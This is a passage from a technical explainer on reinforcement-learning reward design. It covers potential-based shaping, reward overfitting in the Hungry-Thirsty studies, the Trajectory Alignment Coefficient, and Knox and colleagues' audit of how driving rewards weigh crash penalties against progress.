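A designer who tests the flat bonus only in the one-way corridor will find that it works, and the tests will not reveal that it depends on the one-way doors. Knox and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where a penalty for changing lanes may do little harm on a quiet road but also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

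Even a small bonus can do damage. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that waits in an ordinary state until it can move to an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1. From there it can reach the goal, earn a large reward and return to the ordinary state. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 100. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.97 per step. If the designer changes the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to +1, the cycle earns about 0.99 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The best policy is now to stay there, which is the worst policy under the original reward. The researchers attribute the problem to the agent being unable to return to the goal often and being able to linger in a state on the way.

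### A guarantee for the base reward only

The cancellation works whatever the environment's dynamics are, and the potential doesn't have to be accurate. If someone moves the goal, a potential based on the old location will send the agent the wrong way for a while, but the base reward still determines how policies rank. If the base reward is −1 per step, more training can correct the mistake.

The same property preserves any error in the base reward. Suppose a designer repaired the rally reward by keeping v cos α as the base and using −d as the potential. A car that cut a bend would lose points as it left the centre and regain them on the way back, so the shaping would no longer discourage the inside line. It would also no longer discourage sliding along the guard rail, except while the agent was learning. The original penalty reduced collisions because it changed which policy was best. A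 designer who wants both the inside line and few collisions has to penalise collisions in the base reward.

*medR* (2026), a paper on learning medical treatment policies from existing data, raises this objection. Its base reward is mortality, and keeping the ranking unchanged would assume that mortality alone defines ideal treatment. The paper therefore keeps potential functions as indicators of a patient's health but gives up strict invariance. That is reasonable if a patient's condition matters in itself, but the indicators then count as results, and their weights need the same scrutiny as any other trade-off between results.

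Knox recommends writing a reward without shaping first and adding shaping separately, if at all. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see whether the shaped return rises while the base return falls. He says most projects have only one reward function, with the shaping already mixed in. The theorem doesn't apply to those projects because it requires a separate base reward.

### Final states, poor potentials and slow learning

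*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that for tasks of finite length, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every final state. Lunar Lander violates this condition. Its shaping terms leave out γ, and the simulation doesn't reset the potential at the end, so a lander keeps the points for its descent. The distance term is part of the game's aim, not just a hint, because no other term favours the pad. Correcting the shaping would make the game worse, because the distance term would no longer affect how policies are ranked.

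Another objection is that designers may not know a good potential. The ideal potential is the best return the agent can still get from each state. With it, the best action has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. Anyone who knew these values would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate can help. Klassen describes a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is the negative of the estimated number of steps left, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent must collect numbered flags in order, the potential rises with each flag. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the number of open doors as one of the potentials in its gridworld experiments. Opening a door adds a point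 and closing it subtracts the point, so an agent can't gain reward by repeatedly opening and closing it.

A potential can also improve during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* uses guidance from a model that processes images and text, and relies on a later theorem that extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. A bad potential can still waste a lot of training, because the guarantee covers which policy is best but not how soon the agent finds it.

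Even a sensible potential may speed up learning very little. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's starting value estimates. Shaping therefore gives the agent a head start, much like the one Sutton and Barto recommend. It is still useful with neural networks, where starting values are hard to set directly.

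*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit of this head start depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the base reward. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose an agent is 100 metres from the goal, moves 10 centimetres per step, and uses minus the distance as its potential, with γ = 0.99. A step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 1.099 and a step away earns 0.901. Both are positive, so an agent whose estimates start at zero may keep repeating whichever it tries first. Adding 100 to the potential of every state except the goal changes the two rewards to 0.099 and −0.099. But one metre from the goal, the shifted potential makes both rewards negative. The paper proposes such shifts and proves limits on what continuous potentials can do.

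Designers who want to guide the agent more strongly can use an arbitrary bonus and reduce it to zero during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm that does this, restoring the original ranking by the end. The agent still needs enough training afterward to unlearn habits it formed to earn the bonus. According to the paper, one group devised a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one, but another group later showed that the conversion can change the best policy.

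### Guaranteed shaping in practice

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 driving papers used shaping, and none of the eight they studied closely discussed a guarantee. There seems to be no comparable count from 2025 or 2026, but recent papers illustrate both practices. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies how an agent exploits a flawed reward. It uses potential shaping for its hints about position so that they don't add a second flaw and confuse the results.

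*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses rewards written by language models, which include penalties for stagnation and leave out the discount correction. The paper states that these rewards carry no such guarantee. It warns that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer runs, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which run is best. For example, a one-time bonus of 3 for picking up a key may help an agent learn to open a locked door. If the door is already open and each step carries a penalty of 1, the agent still scores higher by making a two-step detour for the key.

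## How designers tune the weights by watching the agent

Designers rarely calculate a number such as the bonus of 3 for picking up a key. They guess it, train an agent, watch what the agent does and adjust the guess. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function within the past year, 22 had refined their latest one by trial and error. The sample was small and came from two large companies and two American universities, but Knox and colleagues found the same practice in every driving paper they surveyed.

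### One round of trial and error

The designer writes a reward, trains an agent on it, watches the agent, decides what is wrong, changes a weight or a term, and trains again.

A designer who writes a reward formula has to list what she cares about, but she may not notice what she has left out. In the survey, where people could give several answers, 15 had started from a reward that someone else had written, 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, and only 10 had specified a performance objective. A borrowed reward has weights that someone tuned for a different learner and perhaps a different environment.

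A training run shows how one agent learned to behave under the reward. Agents explore at random, so a second run with the same weights may end differently. A designer who trains only once can't tell whether a poor result came from a bad weight or from chance.

Watching the agent can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure. In the survey, 18 people watched the finished agent and 12 watched it during training. But a designer sees only the situations that come up. If the trained agent never collides while she watches, collision penalties of 10 and 1,000 give the same returns, and she can't tell by watching which is closer to what she wants. Fifteen people also plotted a performance metric, and six plotted the return from the reward they were changing. A plot of the return shows whether training is still making progress, but it doesn't help compare two versions of a reward, because doubling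 every weight doubles the return of the same behaviour.

It is harder to tell why an agent behaves badly. Suppose the agent in Hungry-Thirsty stands at the water and never fetches food. The reward is wrong if standing there has the highest return, but it may be fine if fetching food has a higher return and the agent hasn't discovered it. Both cases look the same on the screen, but the designer can tell them apart by steering the agent to the food by hand and scoring that run with her reward function. If it scores lower than standing at the water, more training won't help. Only two of the 24 people said they scored example runs. When performance stalled, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings. Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole the agent was exploiting.

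After adjusting the weights, the designer retrains the agent to see whether its behaviour has improved, though the reason isn't always clear. The designer repeats this until satisfied with the latest agent. This process doesn't test whether the same reward would work with another learner.

### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues wanted to know how much this matters. They call a reward function r₁ overfit if it beats some alternative r₂ in the learning contexts used for tuning, D₁, but loses to it across the wider range of contexts, D. Writing M(r, D) for the average task metric after training on r in D:

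M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

They adapted the definition from ordinary machine learning, where a model overfits if it does better than another model on its training examples but worse on examples in general. In their version, the reward function replaces the model, and combinations of learner and environment replace the examples.

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with runs of 200 steps. Each reward function consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when it is hungry but not thirsty, c when it is thirsty but not hungry, and d when it is neither. The task metric, which counts steps without hunger, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. They drew each number from nine values between −1 and 1, discarded functions that plainly reward standing at the water and drinking, and kept 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning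 agents on each function for 2,000 runs and counted the steps without hunger over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and repeated the experiment.

They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two settings put a pair of reward functions in the same order. It is 1 if they always do, −1 if they never do, and 0 if they do so half the time. The pairwise correlations between discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12. The correlation between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 was 0.11. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.12 means that two settings agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing which of two rewards works better in one setting therefore hardly helps predict which works better in another.

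Part of the disagreement over discount factors arises because the discount factor can change which policy is best. With the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], agents were not hungry for about 99,000 of their 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.99, and for about 10,000 at 0.5. This reward penalises hunger more heavily when the agent isn't thirsty. At a discount factor of 0.5, a thirsty agent that never drinks has a return of −0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = −0.1. If it drinks and walks five steps to the food, the walk contributes −0.19 to its return and the eating that follows, discounted to 1/32 of its value, adds about 0.03. The best policy at 0.5 is therefore never to drink, and an agent that learned better would reach that policy sooner.

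The learning rate can't change how a reward ranks policies, because it isn't part of the return. Yet the correlation between results at the two learning rates is just as low, so changing the learner evidently matters even when the ranking stays fixed. But chance also lowers these correlations. Booth and colleagues averaged over ten agents per reward and don't report how closely two batches trained under identical settings would agree, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

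Their follow-up suggests considerable noise. They took the rewards that had performed best in each setting and trained 1,000 more agents on each. The table gives the average number of steps without hunger, taken as the midpoint of each interval they report. The last column shows the results in all four settings for the reward that had performed best at a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05.

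| Discount factor | Learning rate | Winner of the first search | Winner's average | Average of [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 88,000 | 107,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 99,000 | 101,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 77,000 | 54,000 |

In 16 of 18 comparisons, the reward that won the search in a given setting beat the one brought in from another setting, as Booth and colleagues had predicted. The two exceptions were at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, where the reward in the last column did better than the search winner. With 5,196 candidates and ten agents per candidate, the winner of a search is partly lucky.

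The reward that held up so well is a rescaled and shifted version of the task metric. Multiplying [0, 0, 1, 1] by 0.55 and subtracting 0.05 gives [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and since every run lasts 200 steps, the subtraction lowers every policy's return equally. The reward ignores thirst. That made it robust to changes in the discount factor, but at a higher learning rate it did much worse than a reward with a large bonus for being thirsty and fed, which a designer would have had no obvious reason to include.

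The researchers also compared four learning algorithms, Q-learning, A2C, DDQN and PPO. The last three train neural networks and take three to nine minutes per agent, too long to test thousands of reward functions, so the researchers used 107 that experts had written by hand. All 107 make the right policy best at least when food and water are close together. Of the six pairs of algorithms, only PPO and A2C agreed noticeably, with a correlation of 0.25, while the other five pairs had correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

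The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] worked well with DDQN but not with A2C. DDQN agents trained on it spent about 232,000 of a million steps without hunger, while A2C agents spent only 107. When Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap had shrunk by almost half but was still far too large to be luck. They used one fixed group of settings for each algorithm, so the settings may explain some of the difference.

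This kind of overfitting can spoil research as well as products. Suppose a team tunes its reward with a new algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm to see whether it helps. If the score drops, the component may be useful, or the reward may simply suit the algorithm it was tuned with. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two versions of the reward, one that states the task and one that serves as a setting to help a particular algorithm learn. Another team can then keep the first and choose its own version of the second. This resembles Knox's advice to keep shaping separate from the base reward.

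### Thirty experts and four numbers

The same researchers then watched 30 people do the tuning. The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American universities. Each had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, they thought aloud as they chose four reward values, an algorithm and its settings, and trained agents. The screen showed plots of the task metric and the return from the participant's own reward, along with a map of where the agent spent its time. Everyone received $40, and the ten whose submitted configurations trained the best agents received $10 more.

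Food and water were in two random corners, which changed whenever a participant trained a new agent, so participants had to write a reward that worked for every placement. The researchers tested each submitted reward by computing the best policy for it, rather than by training an agent, and checking whether that policy achieved as many steps without hunger as possible. If it didn't, they counted the reward as invalid, however well an agent learned from it.

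Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, and the researchers switched to a four-by-four grid after seeing them struggle. On the smaller grid, 10 of 18 rewards were valid with food and water farthest apart, compared with 4 of 12 on the larger one.

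Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. On the small grid, food and water can be three to nine steps apart, and a rough calculation shows why whether this reward works depends on that distance. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so an agent that reaches the food can eat for about ten steps. The calculation assumes that it eats for exactly ten and never becomes thirsty on the way there.

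| Distance | Walking to the food, hungry | Eating | Walking back, hungry and thirsty | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3 × (−0.05) = −0.15 | 11.35 / 16 = 0.71 |
| 9 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 9 × (−0.05) = −0.45 | 14.05 / 28 = 0.50 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. If we ignore thirst on the way, a round trip to the food earns clearly more than this at distance 3 and about the same at distance 9. But the agent has a 73% chance of covering three steps without becoming thirsty and only a 39% chance of covering nine, so on most long trips it has to turn back without eating. Counting failed trips lowers the average to roughly 0.65 per step at distance 3 and 0.4 at distance 9, so at distance 9 the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. These figures are approximations, but they agree with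 the exact test, in which P23's reward was valid for neighbouring corners and invalid for opposite ones.

P23 remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state. P23 was unlikely to correct the mistake quickly by watching the agent, because a random draw puts food and water in opposite corners only one time in three. Even when they are in opposite corners, an agent that stays at the water looks like one that needs more training.

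### How good a state is, and how long it lasts

Most of the invalid rewards came from judging how good it is to be in each state. Booth and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks into themes and found that 83% had chosen their numbers this way. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which seemed best, and −1 to being both, which seemed worst. Thirst seemed worse than hunger, so P25 gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but the agent receives the 0.3 again at every step it spends at the water. The same rough calculation as before, again assuming no thirst on the way, gives an average of 0.13 per step for a nine-step round trip, so the agent gets more reward by drinking forever.

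Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards adding up or how often the agent would visit a state. Knox and Stone had earlier found a similar habit in non-experts who trained agents with feedback, so studying the subject doesn't seem to remove the habit.

P25's four numbers would have caused less harm if they had been used as potentials, because the agent's reward would have been the change in a number rather than the number itself. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in a state with a potential of 0.3 gives 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step, so the agent would have gained nothing by waiting at the water. The metric would then have determined the best policy.

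Participants in the study didn't need such aids, because every algorithm on offer could learn from the metric alone, yet 97% of them shaped their rewards. The survey suggests this might be a habit, since 15 of its 24 respondents had also shaped their latest reward, usually for harder tasks. A designer who has often seen sparse rewards fail may add shaping before finding out whether a task requires it.

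On average, participants tried 4.1 different reward functions. About half of the participants said they made at least one change because they had noticed a fault. P5, for instance, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would punish the agent on its way back to the water. Others had less reason for the numbers they chose, such as P28, who gave one state "some arbitrary small value".

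### Better rewards that experts gave up

Many participants had already tried a reward function that worked better, with at least one learning algorithm, than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward function each person had tried, using standard settings. They counted someone as having overfit if, with any of the three algorithms, an abandoned reward function beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps without hunger (four steps per run). Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid for the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfit.

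P20 tried the weights [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN agents spent about 138,000 steps without hunger, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which they spent about 1,000.

The test behind the 68% differs from the definition of overfitting because it leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant had used. It therefore doesn't establish that the final reward was better under those conditions, and some people may simply have picked a worse reward. The test also gives each person about nine chances to fail, since it compares the final reward with roughly three abandoned ones under three algorithms. In their appendix, Booth and colleagues apply a stricter measure, the average over all three algorithms. By that measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) discarded a reward that did better than their final one, which is still a large share.

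The incentives may have contributed, because participants got the bonus for how well a trained agent performed, and a reward that is invalid or fits only one algorithm can still train a good agent in a given hour. But designers often face much the same incentive at work, because their employers want a working system.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single task whose metric could be written down. Most participants were students, and they had only an hour. A professional with weeks might catch P23's error. But the participants had only four numbers to set, could see the true metric on the screen, and waited only minutes for an agent to train. A designer with a dozen weights, no agreed metric and a robot to train has a harder job.

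### Scoring a reward without training an agent

Each round of the loop requires a trained agent, which is slow and ties the verdict to one learner. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes a check that needs no training. Someone who knows the task ranks a few recorded runs, and a program calculates whether the reward function ranks them the same way. The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a trajectory being the full record of a run:

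σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. This is Kendall's tau again, in a form that allows for ties. Without ties, it is the share of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1.

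The paper's example is a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten and completes the rest safely has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather leave the car parked. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and this policy) form six pairs, and the two rankings disagree only on this one, so σ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. To correct the ranking, the designer has to raise the crash penalty above 90.

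The coefficient counts every pair equally. The one disagreement behind the fairly high score of 0.67 is over whether a car should drive at all when one trip in ten ends in a crash, so a designer learns more from the list of disagreements than from the score.

The coefficient also depends on which runs the person ranks. The paper recommends choosing runs that look different from one another, such as runs from agents at different stages of training. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 runs and 0.98 with 100. These results are encouraging because a person can rank 12 runs in minutes. However, the test covers one small grid, and a sample from one part of a larger task can miss errors elsewhere.

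Multiplying all the weights by 100 doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential shaping if the compared runs start alike, though both can affect training. This is right for a measure of which behavior gets rewarded, but a high score doesn't mean that a given algorithm will learn from the reward.

### Two small user studies

In the same paper, researchers tested whether the coefficient helps people by asking 11 practitioners to compare pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and pick the better one in each. Each participant did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot comparing the two rankings. The researchers determined which function was better by training agents with three algorithms and a range of settings. Participants picked correctly 65% of the time with the reward functions alone, 93% with the coefficient,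 and 95% with the coefficient and the plot. Without the coefficient, more than half did no better than chance.

The improvement is large, but the task favoured the coefficient. The "expert ranking" behind it came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. A human expert would have made some mistakes, and ranking the runs would have taken time that the study doesn't count.

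In 11 of the 12 pairs, the losing reward gives a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, and the winning reward gives zero or less. Agents trained on these losing rewards spent between one and two steps per run without hunger, compared with 30 to 52 for agents trained on the winners. A participant who knew to avoid P23's mistake could have got almost every answer right without any coefficient. So many participants guessed, which shows how hard it is to predict behaviour from four numbers, even for people who work with reward functions.

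The Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues came closer to ordinary design, because its 11 practitioners set the weights themselves. They watched 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, entered weights, and saw the return of each clip under those weights. Six practitioners also saw the coefficient. The researchers trained agents only after the session.

Those who had seen the coefficient produced an average success rate of 0.63, and the others 0.20. Muslimani and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.042. Recalculating from the individual results gives that value only for a one-sided test, which counts the chance of a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The average of 0.20 comes from one person whose agent succeeded almost every time and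 four whose agents never landed on the pad. If one of those four agents had succeeded as often as the first, the average would have been 0.40. The result is promising, but 11 people are too few to confirm it.

The evidence on effort is a little firmer. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who saw the coefficient rated their workload at 2.8, and the others rated theirs at 4.1. The p-value, 0.018, also appears to be one-sided, but it would still be below 0.05 if doubled. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 49.6 times without it. Because tuning still took so many adjustments, the researchers developed Soft-TAC, which fits the weights to the expert's choices automatically.

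Individual results show how far the score can be trusted. The table lists all 11 participants by the coefficient of their final weights.

| Coefficient | Landings on the pad | Adjustments | Saw the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | 89 | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | 80 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | 19 | Yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | 55 | Yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | 8 | No |
| 0.64 | 99% | 86 | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | 5 | Yes |
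| 0.61 | 0% | 21 | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | 16 | Yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | 54 | No |
| 0.24 | 0% | 79 | No |

The weights with the three lowest scores failed, and those with the two highest worked. In between, the coefficient predicts success poorly. Four people scored between 0.61 and 0.68, and each of their agents landed on the pad either almost always or never. The number of adjustments was no better a predictor, since one person succeeded after five and another failed after 79.

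The weights that scored 0.68 ranked most of the expert's clips correctly, even though they penalised the main engine so heavily that descending was not worthwhile. The clips came from agents trained on other rewards, and an agent trained on these weights could learn behaviour that none of the clips showed.

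## Testing a reward function on cases its designers never tried

A designer can compare a reward function with human judgement by describing two drives on paper, adding up what each reward term would contribute, and checking whether people would choose the drive with the higher return. Because the drives don't have to be recorded from an agent, she can include events that never came up during tuning.

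Knox demonstrates this with a car that gets a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a collision. A drive with four steps of progress followed by a crash returns 4 − 1 = 3, while staying parked returns 0, so the reward function ranks the crash higher. Knox says comparing such pairs is the most powerful method he knows of for finding mistakes in a reward function.

The formula alone is often not enough to calculate a return. Over the same driving time, a reward of 1 per step adds up to ten times as much if the car acts ten times a second instead of once. The designer also has to know what ends a run and how long a run can last.

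### An audit of 19 papers

Knox and colleagues gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end a run, so they wrote to the papers' authors for the missing details. The table lists their eight checks. They treat a failure on any of the first five as a fault and a failure on any of the last three as a warning.

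| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a method, with no guarantee | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| 2. Wrong order | The reward ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 reward functions failed |
| 3. Too much risk | Driving outranks parking even at a high crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained agent earns reward by behaving badly | One mild case, in a rally game |
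| 5. Missing terms | The reward ignores a result that matters | 10 of 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same result | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to suit a learner | 8 of 8 design processes that authors disclosed |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

For the first check, the researchers looked for shaping terms and then for a guarantee or an argument that the terms were safe. Thirteen papers clearly used shaping, two arguably did, and four did not. Some designers rewarded overtaking or penalised any steering away from straight ahead, and one penalised having the turn signal on. Of the eight papers with shaping that the researchers studied closely, only three reported their agents' return. If an agent in one of the other five often collides, a reader can't tell whether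 it failed to maximise its reward or maximised a bad one.

Several of these results depend on judgement. To look for missing terms, Knox and colleagues drew up their own list of what a driving reward should cover, including fuel, wear on the car, obeying the law and the passengers' experience. Someone with a shorter list would find fewer gaps. Knox and colleagues also suspect that they found no disastrous loopholes because designers had already removed them by trial and error. This is only partly reassuring, because trial and error removes a loophole only if an agent finds it during tuning.

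### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, the researchers compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. The check covered nine reward functions, because a collision appeared to be impossible in one of the ten closely studied papers. The table gives the estimated undiscounted returns.

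| Driving task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, 2018 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowded streets, 2019 | Rises with speed | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, 2017 | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, 2018 | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, 2020 | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town, 2020 (another paper) | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
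| Motorway, 2019 | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Rally game, 2018 | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the first two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash. For the crowded streets, the audit gives a crash return of −516, which leaves out the part of the penalty that rises with speed. The table uses −2,342, which is consistent with the rest of the researchers' calculation.

The penalties in the other rows are tiny compared with what the car earns by driving. The 2018 town reward adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so a car driving at 60 km/h earns 600 points a second and makes up for the 100-point collision penalty in a sixth of a second. In the 2017 town reward, using the units Knox and colleagues give, a collision that wrecks the car subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre.

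The researchers had to assume speeds and trip lengths to get these figures, but the rankings don't depend much on the exact values. Under the 2018 town reward, two seconds of driving at 60 km/h earn more than the 1,100 points the assumed crash subtracts, 1,000 of which are for a second in the oncoming lane.

The rally reward deserves an exception, as the researchers note, because a crash in a racing game hurts nobody. Excluding that reward, six of eight reward functions fail. The motorway reward is also a doubtful case. Its simulated car can't go slower than 40 km/h, so it could not park during training, and the researchers assigned 0 to not using the car at all.

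All nine reward functions rank a completed trip highest, so an agent that can finish safely has no reason to crash. The wrong order matters when the car can't finish safely, for example in fog so thick that setting off means an almost certain collision. The car should then stay where it is, but seven of the nine would reward it more for setting off.

The method also works for pairs of policies that never crash. Suppose a term rewards the share of the route that the car covers. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather use the taxi that cancels, so even this simple term wrongly scores the two services equally.

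### From a penalty to a crash rate

A reward function can rank a crash that is sure to happen below parking and still favour very dangerous driving. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1 km trip, a parked car gets 0, and a crash carries a penalty K. A crash halfway then scores 500 − K. If K is 100, the score is 400, so crashing ranks above parking. Any K above 500 ranks that crash below parking, whether K is 501 or 500 million.

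The third check tells such penalties apart by mixing completed trips with crashes. Let p be the share of trips that the car completes, and let the rest end in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving has the same expected return as staying parked:

p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

With a penalty of 1,500, a crash returns −1,000 and a completed trip returns 1,000. The equation becomes 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 0, so p is 0.5. At that rate, the car completes one trip of 1 km for every trip that ends in a crash after half a kilometre, which is one crash per 1.5 km. The reward function therefore ranks a car that crashes less often than this above one that stays parked.

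To find the penalty for a chosen crash rate, the designer can solve the same equation for the number of completed trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (K − 500) / 1,000

Each completed trip is 1 km long, and the trip with the crash adds another 0.5 km. The distance per crash is therefore (K − 500) / 1,000 + 0.5 = K / 1,000 kilometres. If the designer wants at most one crash per 500,000 km, she needs a penalty of 1,000 × 500,000 = 500 million, which is five million times the original 100. The crash location cancels out because driving earns 1,000 points per kilometre, and at the indifference point the points earned between one crash and the next equal the penalty.

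The junction reward from section one gives a parked car −1, so its indifference point is

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

so driving ranks above waiting even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. At about 20 metres per crossing, this is one crash per 0.11 km.

That calculation uses the clear-view version of the task, where runs last at most 20 seconds. When something blocks the view, a run can last 60 seconds, and a car that waits throughout gets −3. If the other returns stay the same, p falls to 0.65, and the reward function ranks driving above waiting even if the car crashes on one crossing in three. The designers presumably allowed more time so that the car could be careful, but the longer limit also increases the penalty for never crossing.

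For comparison, the researchers estimated how far American drivers travel between police-recorded crashes. They divided the distance for drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, a rough allowance for the effect of alcohol, to estimate the distance for drunk drivers of that age. Because 16-year-olds can legally drive sober but not drunk, the researchers use the two figures as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. All nine reward functions allow a higher crash rate than the estimate for drunk teenagers. The strictest, for crowded streets, sets the limit at one crash per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times that estimate.

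The comparison is crude because police records miss many minor collisions, and a kilometre of junctions or crowded streets is more dangerous than an average kilometre of road. But even if these two differences account for a factor of 100, a factor of 20 remains unexplained.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would give designers a reason to choose one penalty over another. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. If each kilometre of driving were worth a net $1, a penalty of that size would make the reward favour driving only if it caused fewer than one death per 11.6 million km on average. Someone would still have to decide whose benefits and risks to count, but others could at least examine the assumptions.

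### Would the car ever move?

One objection to a crash penalty of 500 million is that the car would learn never to move. An agent that crashes every 10 km earns 10,000 points between crashes and then loses 500 million, so it does better by staying parked. That is the right decision for such a bad driver on a real road, but in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, it keeps the agent from getting the practice it needs.

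Knox and colleagues reply that designers can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. In the 1 km example, driving outranks parking only while the penalty is below 1,000 times the number of kilometres between crashes. An agent that crashes every 10 km needs a penalty below 10,000, while one that crashes every 1,000 km can learn with a penalty of almost a million. Because no fixed penalty suits an agent both early in training and once it is fully trained, the researchers treat the low penalty as temporary shaping and keep the true reward function unchanged.

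This is a good answer in principle, but they didn't test it and list a demonstration as future work. It can also fail in practice, because some training programs clip rewards, replacing any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. In his slides, Knox warns about a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the program clips rewards at −1 and +1, the two outcomes have equal weight, and a car that crashes on almost half its trips still scores higher than a parked one.

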